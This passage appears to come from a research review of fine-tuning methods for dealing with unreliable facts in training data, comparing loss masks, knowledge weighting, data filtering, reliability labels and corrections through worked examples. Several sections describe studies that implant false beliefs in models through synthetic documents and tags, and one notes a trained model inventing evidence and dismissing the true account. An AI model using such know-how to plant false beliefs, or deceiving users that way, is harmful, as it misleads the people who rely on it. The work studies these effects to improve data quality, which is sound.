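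A trainer could apply the KL term to words that a fact-checker had flagged. Masking "Portugal" only means the model isn't trained to write that word, while the KL term would also penalise other changes to the prediction at that point. The KL term wouldn't correct the arthritis belief, since it favours whatever the model predicted before. Nobody seems to have tested this on doubtful facts.

### Masking by uncertainty instead of truth

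Liu and colleagues choose which tokens to mask without using any information about whether the text is true. In each batch, they mask the 20% of tokens where the model's prediction has the highest entropy and the 20% where its prediction has moved furthest from the original model's. The two sets overlap, so together they cover roughly 27% of the tokens. They aim to prepare a model for reinforcement learning without narrowing the range of solutions it can produce. They train on mathematical solutions already filtered for correctness.

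This criterion can't separate true facts from false ones, because neither quantity depends on the target word. After "Benedict is in", the model's prediction is the same whether the text continues with "Hubbard County" or "Portugal", so the method masks both or neither. It would probably leave "arthritis" in the loss, since the model gives that word a fairly high probability.

The mask also needs its extra terms. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved on four mathematics tests:

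| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.0 | 39.1 |
| Mask alone | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Mask with both extra terms | 41.7 | 43.1 |

Masking the wrong tokens can lower scores. On one of the four tests, the smaller model scored 46.3% after SFT but only 35.0% when Liu and colleagues masked a random 10% of the tokens and kept the extra terms. This result is for mathematical steps rather than facts, but it is a reason to check how much useful text a fact-checker's false alarms would remove.

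### Weighting examples by what the model knows

A trainer can also reduce the weight of an unfamiliar example without removing it. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) introduces knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, which first asks the base model each training question five times. Each prompt contains a different random set of three example questions with answers. A judge model compares each response with the reference answer, and the share of correct responses is the knowledge score $k$. (The earlier scheme of Gekhman and colleagues sorts facts into categories instead.) The weight on the whole example is then

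$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6}$$

An example the model always gets right has a weight of 1, one it gets right in two out of five tries has a weight of 1/2, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6.

If the score is zero, the trainer also adds an "I don't know" token to the end of the reference answer. The model still learns to write "Hubbard County", at one sixth of the usual strength, and then to mark the answer as doubtful. This worked better than replacing the answer with the token. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, the model answered about 26% of questions correctly without marking the answer as doubtful when it was trained with the token after the answer, compared with 21% when it was trained with the token in place of the answer.

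R-Tuning, adapted to use the same token, was the main comparison. The results below are for Llama 3.2 3B, with accuracy counting an answer as correct even if the token follows it:

| Test | Method | Accuracy | Correct answers marked doubtful | Wrong answers marked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 50.2% | 89.5% |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 11.4% | 56.1% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 19.7% | 75.3% | 89.6% |
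| | Knowledge-weighted | 18.5% | 21.6% | 51.1% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 64.6% | 44.4% | 73.7% |
| | Knowledge-weighted | 62.6% | 3.7% | 22.2% |

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning seldom marks a correct answer as doubtful, but it leaves many wrong answers unmarked, including more than three quarters of those on SciQ. The weights may partly explain this, because the one-sixth weight applies to the token that marks doubt as well as to the answer. When the researchers gave every example the same weight, the share of correct HaluEval answers marked doubtful rose from 11.4% to 22.3%.

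Weighting without the token raised average accuracy on the three tests from 38.0% to 39.2%, and from 39.8% to 41.2% for a Qwen model. The gains are small, but they suggest that the token, not the weights, causes the method's slight loss of accuracy on Llama.

Accurate scoring also matters. The judge model agreed with a human annotator on more than 93% of the answers in a sample, while exact matching agreed on 63% to 71%. Using exact matching instead of the judge model for the knowledge scores more than doubled the number of correct HaluEval answers that the final model marked as doubtful.

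The method has a serious flaw when facts are unreliable, because it scores the model as if the reference answer were true. If the reference answer says that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, a model that already believes this scores 1 and trains on the error at full weight. If the trainer corrects the answer, the same model scores 0. The correction then gets the lowest possible weight, followed by "I don't know".

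### Removing unfamiliar examples

NOVA, one of the baselines in the PRISM tests, removes unfamiliar examples completely. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, have the base model answer each instruction several times and compute

$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{\text{share of responses that match the target}}{\text{spread of the responses}}$$

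For the numerator, a separate model groups responses that mean the same thing and finds the group that best matches the training answer. The denominator measures how much the responses vary in the model's internal representations. An example therefore scores well if the model answers consistently and agrees with the training answer.

Familiarity alone favours simple examples, so Si and colleagues also rank the data by quality, using a reward model trained on expert judgements. They average the two ranks and keep the top 5%. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on a version of Alpaca with answers written by GPT-4. FActScore measures the accuracy of biographies, and MT-Bench measures how well the model follows instructions in conversation:

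| Training data | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both | 50.5 | 64.6 |

Familiarity clearly matters here, since selecting for it alone raised factual accuracy by almost 14 points, though it made the model much worse at following instructions. But three existing filters that don't measure familiarity scored 46.7 to 47.2 with the same amount of data, achieving more than half of NOVA's gain over the full set. The main comparison also has no random 5% sample, so it is unclear how much a smaller training set helps by itself.

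Removing examples can also lower accuracy. In the tests of knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, training only on questions the model could already answer gave lower accuracy than ordinary SFT on two of the three sets. For doubtful facts, NOVA would tend to remove Hubbard County along with Portugal and keep the arthritis claim. It would also keep or remove each answer as a whole, so it couldn't keep the gas sentence and remove the one about arthritis.

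### Confidence before and after post-training

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, NOVA and the entropy mask all assume that a model's confidence, or the consistency of its answers, shows what it knows. This assumption holds better for base models than for chat models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and to their post-trained versions, which had gone through SFT and further training as assistants. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95 (a geometric mean). The last two columns below follow from their counts:

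| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Confident answers that are right, base | Confident answers that are right, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Post-training increased confident errors 10- to 35-fold. The exact size of the increase is uncertain because the paper's counts vary between tests. For Qwen3 8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in a test of prompt formats. Post-training also produced many more confident correct answers, so high confidence remained informative, though much less reliable.

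SFT accounts for part of the change. In a series of Llama 3.1 8B models saved after each stage of training, confident errors rose from 63 to 258 after SFT, to 621 after training on preferences between answers, and to 852 after reinforcement learning. In a similar Mistral series, confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, but that model had begun to answer in full sentences, which lowers the average probability. Its uncertainty about the first word of its answer fell by 37%.

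Sampling the model again doesn't solve the problem. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that a post-trained model had confidently answered wrong, the model repeated 68.4% of its errors. They also tested semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. It ranked right answers above wrong ones 78% of the time for base models, but only 51% of the time for post-trained ones, barely better than chance.

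Asaria and colleagues report a better result for chat models, using the average log-probability of the answer instead of agreement between samples. Across six models, right answers scored higher than wrong ones 73% to 86% of the time. Both studies drew their questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, so the choice of signal may explain much of the difference. Token probabilities can reveal some doubt even when every sample gives the same answer.

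Acting on that doubt, however, also loses many correct answers. After Asaria and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to decline questions on which it had low confidence, it answered only 38% of the test questions. It answered about 32% of all questions correctly, down from roughly 55% before the training, and about 6% incorrectly. The previous section's figure of 36% for confident wrong answers must therefore come from a more permissive threshold, so the results of a confidence-based gate depend heavily on where the threshold is set.

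Asaria and colleagues also tried the opposite, giving low-confidence questions more weight so that the model would memorise the answers. This did not reduce hallucination on new questions. In knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, reversing the weights to favour unfamiliar examples made the model more likely to mark its correct answers as doubtful.

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning and NOVA both score their examples with a base model, which seems the right choice on this evidence. A trainer who starts from a chat model could score examples with its base version, if that is available, though the two models may not have learned exactly the same facts. Even a base model gives some false answers with high confidence, and these probably include popular misconceptions that appear often in its pretraining text, such as the arthritis claim.

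## Labelling unreliable text instead of masking it

Masks and weights limit how much a model learns from a doubtful statement. A trainer could instead keep the statement and add a label, such as "unverified" or the name of its source, so that the model learns it less firmly. Some labels need no new fact-checking because an official body has already corrected the error. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) looks for such errors in public training datasets. For example, the European Union publishes corrections to its laws, and the Retraction Watch database lists retracted papers.

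A label works only if the model connects it with the claim during training, and the SFT loss doesn't require this. The loss rewards the model for predicting the words after the label, whether or not the model treats them as doubtful.

### Learning which tags to trust

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn from experience which labels to trust. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, in two stages:

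1. The model trained on questions and answers about the aliases ("What did xyz do?" "Queen") and on separate definitions saying who each alias was. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the unreliable tag never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. These definitions were all correct, but half of those with a familiar tag had the reliable one and half the unreliable one.

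Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the difference small but significant across 20 runs. The difference was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, and it grew with model size.

Their explanation uses the same comparison of gradients that sets the token weights in CaMeLS. After the first stage, the gradient from a definition with the reliable tag aligned more closely with the gradients from questions about that alias, so a training step on the definition improved the answers more.

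The tag's accuracy also mattered. When only half the definitions with the reliable tag were correct, the model treated both tags alike. When 95% were correct, the model absorbed the wrong ones more than it absorbed correct definitions with the other tag. A model would therefore be more likely to absorb an annotator's isolated error, like the Portugal claim, if the rest of the dataset was good. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar effect with annotations that mark one answer option. The more often the annotations were right in training, the more the models followed them when they were misleading.

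It is hard to explain why definitions with a new tag did better on the direct questions than those with the reliable tag. Perhaps the first stage made the model learn less from both familiar tags. When the researchers merged the two stages into one, definitions with the reliable tag did better.

The model also does not seem to retain the label. A simple classifier applied to its activations could not identify which tag an alias's definition had carried, at least when the tag came before the alias. So the label can affect how well the model learns a claim even if the model cannot later warn a user that the claim came from a poor source.

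Ordinary words worked only partly as tags. In a run without the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used "is" and "is not". The model learned names better from "is", but "is" had no advantage on questions about attributes such as the country where a person lived.

### Source names in pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied how labels affect the amount of knowledge a model can store. They trained models on biographies of invented people and estimated how many bits of information each model held per parameter. They then made seven eighths of the training text "junk", consisting of biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely to learn. The table shows how many times less useful knowledge the models stored than a model that saw each useful fact 100 times without junk:

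| Times the model saw each useful fact | Loss with junk | Loss with junk, useful text marked by a special token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | up to 20-fold | 2-fold |
| 300 | 3-fold | none |

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a source name such as wikipedia.org at the start of each paragraph. Nobody told the models what the token meant, so they must have learned that the text after it was worth storing.

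However, the experiment distinguished useful text from junk by how often its facts recurred, not by whether they were true. Junk that repeatedly described only 1,000 people did no harm to the model's knowledge of the useful facts. Popular misconceptions also recur, so a model could learn to prioritize a source full of claims like the arthritis one.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) later tested source names on real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They put each website's domain name in front of its documents and left the name out of the loss. A model with 1.6 billion parameters performed as well after 160 billion tokens as a standard model did after 240 billion. The last tenth of training had no labels, because a model trained only with labels does badly without them. When tested without labels on one set of science questions, such a model scored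 28.8%, compared with 42.7% after standard training. Scrambled domain names also worked, so the labels seem to help mainly by grouping documents from the same source, not by indicating which sites are trustworthy.

Labels for quality have been less successful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses let a model reach the standard result with 60 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, but quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that labels placed before the text speed up pretraining only if they are fine-grained. A label with just two values, "reliable" and "unreliable", is about as coarse as possible. However, these experiments measured general performance, so such a label might still affect which facts a model learns.

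Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that training with labels makes a model worse at working out from a short prompt what kind of text it is dealing with. This could affect short questions such as "Where is Benedict?"

### Warnings on false documents

Slocum and colleagues, whose experiments on implanted beliefs are covered in the knowledge editing section, ran the most direct test of warnings. They generated documents about a false claim and put a disclaimer at the top of each one. One version said that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts.

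When asked, models easily recognised from the disclaimers that the documents were false, but training on them still implanted the false beliefs. The warnings weakened belief in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. Warnings in training conversations had the same effects.

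This is a poor result for doubtful facts, which are usually plausible. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability a model gave to a false answer before training predicted fairly well how successfully training would implant it, with an $R^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. A claim like the arthritis one, to which a model may already assign a high probability, would be among the easiest to reinforce.

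Changing the apparent source made no clear difference either. Belief was about as strong whether the documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones or none at all. However, *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when models read conflicting claims in a prompt, they prefer claims from more credible sources. The source evidently matters more when a model reads a text in a prompt than when it learns from the text in training.

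Even in a prompt, models don't discount bad sources enough. Suppose a source recommends one of four answers, is right with probability $r$, and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three. By Bayes' rule, its recommendation should change the log-odds of the recommended answer by

$$\log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

This is zero at $r = 0.25$, where the source is only guessing, and negative below that. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards the recommended answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 25% or 0%.

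Random tags affected learning when explicit warnings mostly didn't, probably in part because the tags had helped the model predict something. In the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, relying on text with the unreliable tag led to wrong answers and a higher loss. Ignoring the warnings in Slocum and colleagues' experiment carried no such penalty. The amount of repetition also differed. Slocum and colleagues' standard training set had 40,000 documents about each claim, and belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. A warning might have more effect on a claim that occurs only once.

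If the first reason is right, a trainer should teach the model what the label means before relying on it. The fine-tuning data would include claims already known to be true or false, labelled accordingly, and questions whose answers show which label to trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this only on toy data.

### Tying a claim to its context

One instruction did prevent a model from believing the false story. Slocum and colleagues trained the model on conversations with a prompt that set out the story, said it was false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model did not believe the story. The same kind of instruction also helped when they trained on documents, but less reliably. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, without changing its ordinary beliefs.

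A simpler cause may have contributed. The prompt contains the false story and an instruction to follow it, which already makes the false answer probable, so the SFT loss hardly pushes the model to learn it. But the longer disclaimer also summarised the story and didn't prevent belief, so the instruction to pretend must matter as well.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a similar explanation for unwanted behaviour. A training prompt that asks for the behaviour makes it less common later, because training then puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. The behaviour may still appear when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that these prompts work better if they already produce the behaviour before training, and describes several cases where they hardly produce it. Facts should be easier to elicit this way, since a prompt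 can state them.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tied false claims to a tag on a much larger scale. They wanted the model to believe whatever the tag contained, so that one model could serve many safety tests. Their training set covered about 10,000 invented false facts, with 200 to 500 documents for each. Every document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside the tag, and they computed the loss only on the document. They also included ordinary requests with no fact in the tag, and put true facts in the tag so that the model would not learn to treat it as a sign of falsehood.

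When the tag contained a new false fact, the original Qwen3 8B model acted on it without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The belief held up less well when challenged than one implanted by training on documents about that fact alone.

The more useful result for keeping doubtful facts out is that the model kept most of its ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, whereas ordinary training on documents about one false fact damaged that ability. It seems that a model can be trained on a great many false documents and keep much of the falsehood tied to the tag. But the test used general examples of real and fictional things, so it doesn't show whether, without the tag, the model believed the specific false claims in its training documents.

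The method also trains the model to accept whatever the tag contains, an unwelcome side effect for labelling unreliable text. In one example, the model invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true account as outdated. A trainer would have to keep users from writing the tag themselves.

A tag can also affect when a model mentions a claim without affecting whether the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues put a short tag before each document and excluded the tag from the loss. Combined with ordinary web text in the training data, the tag made the model much less likely to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations, but the model's belief in the fact remained strong. A trainer who checked only whether the model volunteered a doubtful claim could wrongly conclude that the tag had worked.

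### Training on corrections

The warnings above came before text that still asserted the false claim. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) pair each false claim with a "false" label and a correction, and train the model to reject the claim or write the correction. They used 1,611 claims from fact-checkers and mixed them with ordinary questions and answers from SQuAD.

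With these claims making up 5% of the data, average accuracy on TruthfulQA across four models rose from 40.1% to 52.5%. The models rejected 76.0% of 200 new false claims, up from 45.8%. The results for Mistral 7B show the effect of using more or fewer:

| Share of labelled false claims | TruthfulQA | New false claims rejected | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.3% | 47.5% | 58.4% |
| 2% | 47.8% | 64.5% | 58.2% |
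| 5% | 55.8% | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 83.5% | 57.1% |
| 20% | 56.8% | 85.0% | 55.2% |

The comparison has no model trained on the SQuAD questions alone, so some of the improvement may come from those questions. The rejection test contains only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would get full marks. Raza and colleagues leave the risk of rejecting too much to later work. The gain on TruthfulQA makes it less likely that the model merely learned to reject claims indiscriminately.

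The skill carried over only partly to other subjects. After training on health claims alone, a model rejected 84.2% of new false claims about health, but 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics.

This is the most promising of the labelling methods here for the arthritis claim, because the trainer can supply a correction. If nobody can verify a claim, the trainer has no correction to write, and a "false" label could be wrong.

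### What a label costs compared with a mask

Masking a doubtful claim avoids directly training the model to produce it, whether or not the model understands why. But if the claim turns out to be true, the model won't have been trained on it. Labelling keeps the claim available and could in principle let the model explain that one document places Benedict in Portugal but gives no source. This requires the model to connect the warning to the claim, which it mostly failed to do for plausible claims in Slocum and colleagues' tests.

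The same weakness makes wrong labels less harmful. A fact-checker with the error rates described earlier would flag many true details along with the false ones. Masking would stop the model from learning those true details, whereas a warning that hardly affects plausible claims would let it learn most of them, along with the plausible errors.

The label's position also matters. A masked label before the claim can only influence how the model learns the claim. If the label is part of the training target, the model also learns to produce it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains a model this way on harmful text, with a warning token inserted at random positions. During generation, a search procedure avoids continuations that are likely to lead to the token. A similar token could steer a model away from doubtful claims, provided the model learned to expect it after doubtful claims it had not seen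 labelled.

A trainer could also combine a label with a mask, leaving "Benedict is in Portugal" out of the loss but training on a note after it that the claim has no source. VeriFY does much the same with a model's wrong answers. The model would learn to question the claim without learning to write it, though this might not help when a user simply asks where Benedict is.

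## One doubtful fact under each method

A small calculation shows how differently these methods would treat the same sentence. Suppose a fine-tuning answer says where Benedict is. One version names Hubbard County, which is true, and another names Portugal, which is false. To keep the comparison fair, the example assumes the model gives the first word of either place the same probability. All the starting probabilities below are invented.

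- **Case A:** the word has a probability of 0.2, and the model's favourite, "Louisiana", has 0.5.
- **Case B:** the word has a probability of 0.8, and its strongest rival has 0.1. This could be the same model later in training, or another model that already believed the claim.

PRISM also needs a support weight, which is one minus the risk score. We assume it is 0.5 in both cases, as it might be if a labeller found no evidence either way.

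### The push on a single word

In Case A, ordinary SFT pushes the word's logit up by 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Under a loss mask, the push is zero.

Selective abstention learning, with its cap of 0.5, moves part of the target to the rejection token:

$$\alpha = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{0.2}{0.5}\right) = 0.3$$

The word keeps 0.7 of the target, so the push on it is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. "Louisiana" is pushed down by 0.5, as under SFT, so the model moves away from its old answer just as fast, but some of the gain goes to the rejection token instead of the new answer.

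PRISM does nothing extra in Case A. Its first gate requires the target to be the model's most probable word, but "Louisiana" is more probable, so the target gets the full SFT push of 0.8.

In Case B, the SFT push is only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Selective abstention learning now reduces to SFT on this word, because the word is the favourite and $\alpha$ is zero. (The penalty on needless rejection adds a little. If the rejection token had a probability of 0.01, the extra push on the word would be about 0.008.)

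PRISM's first gate is open in Case B, and so is its second. Halving the word's probability gives 0.4, and sharing out the difference raises the strongest rival from 0.1 to 0.3, so the word stays ahead. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, the condition is

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.08 \ \ge\ 0.1 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.5) = 0.06$$

The penalty then pushes the word down by $\lambda \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4\lambda$. Ignoring normalisation, this cancels the SFT push at $\lambda = 0.5$.

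| Method | Push in Case A | Push in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Loss mask | 0 | 0 |
| Selective abstention learning | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| PRISM | +0.8 | +0.2 − 0.4λ |

#### PRISM as a token weight

At $\lambda = 0.5$, the pushes on all the other words cancel too, so PRISM has the same effect on this word as a mask. More generally, the gradients that Xu and colleagues derive imply that, with both gates open, PRISM is equivalent to SFT with the token weight

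$$w_t = 1 - \lambda\, r_t\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

again ignoring normalisation. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the weight in Case B is 0.8. It falls as the model becomes more confident, and it can become negative, which an ordinary mask can't do. If the model gave "arthritis" a probability of 0.98 and the risk score were still 0.5, the weight would be −1.45, and training would make the word slightly less likely.

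Normalisation strengthens the penalty. If a third of the tokens are in fact spans, the two pushes in Case B cancel at a $\lambda$ of about 0.17 instead of 0.5. At the recommended $\lambda$ of 0.1, the word still gets a net push of +0.08.

The second gate exempts the riskiest claims from the penalty, and in Case B it closes once the risk rises above about 0.58.

#### Opposite situations

Selective abstention learning intervenes when the model prefers a different word to the target, while PRISM intervenes when the model already prefers the target. Using both would still leave a gap. Suppose training raises the target's probability from its level in Case A, and "Louisiana" keeps the same share of the remaining probability. Selective abstention learning stops holding the target back at about 38%, when it becomes the model's top choice, but PRISM's second gate doesn't open until about 77%. Between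 those points, the target gets ordinary SFT under both methods.

This calculation is the same whether the word is "Hubbard" or "Portugal". PRISM could treat the two words differently only if the labeller gave them different support weights, and a mask could only if someone decided which to remove. Altinisik and colleagues made that decision using reference answers where they had them. The answers to their checking questions had no reference, so for those they relied on whether two judge models agreed.

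### Methods that follow the document

CaMeLS would give the place name the same high weight in Case A and Case B, so the model would learn Portugal as efficiently as Hubbard County.

SEAL's reward likewise favours self-edits that teach whichever location the document gives. Zweiger and colleagues mention that a separate teacher model could write the self-edits for a student model. A better-informed teacher might identify Portugal as the wrong location, but the same reward would still train it to teach Portugal.

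Knowledge editing inserts whatever answer the trainer supplies. In Case A, an edit would replace "Louisiana" with that answer, and the model would then give it confidently. In Case B, the edit would have little left to change. Someone must first find the claim, because model editing methods require the trainer to know already which facts or tokens to update, as Hu and colleagues point out. Longer claims take more preparation. When Slocum and colleagues used AlphaEdit on false stories with several parts, they had to convert each clause into a separate one-sentence claim.

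### Methods that follow the model

Deductive closure training has the model judge whether a whole sentence is true, which differs from predicting the next word. A model could give "Hubbard" a probability of 0.2 and still rate the full sentence "Benedict is in Hubbard County" as plausible. Unless the trainer marks the sentence as trusted, the method can still drop the Hubbard County claim because it is unfamiliar, or keep the Portugal claim because the model already treats it as true.

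Akyürek and colleagues also suggest a contrastive version, which would train the model to give accepted statements a higher probability than rejected ones. This would make mistakes more harmful. Wrongly rejecting Hubbard County would push the model away from a true fact, whereas the standard method only leaves that fact out of training.

Self-distillation has no effect on the word at first, because the model and its frozen earlier copy still agree. In Case A, the first step therefore gives the full push of 0.8, and the penalty grows as the model moves away from the copy. With the main settings from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and assuming the remaining 0.3 of the probability is spread thinly over many words, the training loss and the penalty balance when the new word has a probability of about two thirds, with nearly all of the rest on "Louisiana". In Case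 B, they balance when the word's probability is about 99%. Whether a claim is true or false, the method leaves some probability on the old answer if the claim is new to the model, but barely restrains a claim the model already believes.

STABLE's gate would test the finished update for damage to earlier answers. If that damage depends mainly on how much the new and old subjects overlap, it is a poor sign that the new fact is false. Both versions of the sentence have the same subject, Benedict, so updates of similar size should damage much the same facts. The gate would probably merge both, shrink both or reject both. An update in Case B should pass more easily, because the model has less to change. Hoy and Celik acknowledge that a strict gate can reject updates that would have helped overall.

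### A label on the sentence

A reliability label, by contrast, can leave almost unchanged how strongly training pushes the model toward "Portugal". In the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the training loss was essentially the same for definitions with either tag, even though the model later relied on them to different degrees. A trainer looking only at the loss on "Portugal" therefore could not tell whether the label had worked.

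The effect also depended on word order. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the tag made a difference only if the name came last in the definition. "Benedict is in Portugal" similarly puts the location last, but a label might have no effect on "Portugal is where you will find Benedict", which puts it first.

If the model has learned what an "unreliable" label means, the label should make it rely less on the sentence. That helps if the sentence names Portugal but does harm if it names Hubbard County. An ordinary warning is less likely to work. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. According to a news report on the study, *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, the beliefs persisted even when the documents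 repeated the warning many times or attributed the claim to an unreliable source, such as a debunked conspiracy website.

Giving the right answer in the document helped more, but models trained with specific corrections still showed the false belief 39.9% of the time on average, across six claims. Raza and colleagues got more encouraging results by training models directly to reject false claims or write the correction. For the Portugal sentence, a trainer who knows the truth would probably do better to train on a question with the right answer than to add a correction to a document that repeats the error.

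### The methods compared

In the table, "outside evidence" means evidence that comes from neither the model nor the training text, such as a fact-checker's verdict.

| Method | What it changes | What decides | Does that signal carry information about truth? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | All trainable weights, through every target token | How improbable the target is | No | None beyond the training itself |
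| Loss mask | Which tokens count in the loss | Labels on tokens or passages | Yes, if the labels rest on outside evidence | Accurate labels, and true facts lost to wrong ones |
| Selective abstention learning | The target for words the model fails to predict | The target's probability relative to the favourite's | No, it measures surprise | A new token, and a wider search if the trainer also uses its decoding method |
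| PRISM | Confidence in risky words the model already prefers | Risk labels and the model's probabilities | Only through the labels | Marking facts, risks and dependencies throughout the data |
| CaMeLS | The weight of each token | Learned usefulness for answering questions about a document | No, the document supplies the answers | Documents with questions, and memory-hungry training, but little extra work per new document |
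| Deductive closure training | Which statements the model trains on | The model's own truth estimates and their consistency | Some, but not where the model is confidently wrong | Generating and judging several statements for each seed |
| SEAL | The text the model trains on | Answers to questions about the passage after an update | No, unless the trainer replaces the passage's answers with verified ones | Questions for every training passage, and a trial update for every self-edit |
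| STABLE | The strength of a finished update | Change on questions about earlier passages | No, unless those questions have verified answers | Up to six measurements per update, one at full strength and five during the search |
| Knowledge editing | Selected weights, for one chosen answer | The trainer's request | Only if the trainer has checked the answer | Finding each fact and its answer, and damage that builds up over many edits |
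| Self-distillation | How far the model's predictions can move | The predictions of an earlier copy | Only what the earlier copy already knew | Running a second copy of the model during training |
| Reliability label | The text around the claim | What the model has learned about the label | Yes, if the label is accurate and the model has learned to use it | Evidence for each label, and examples that teach its meaning |
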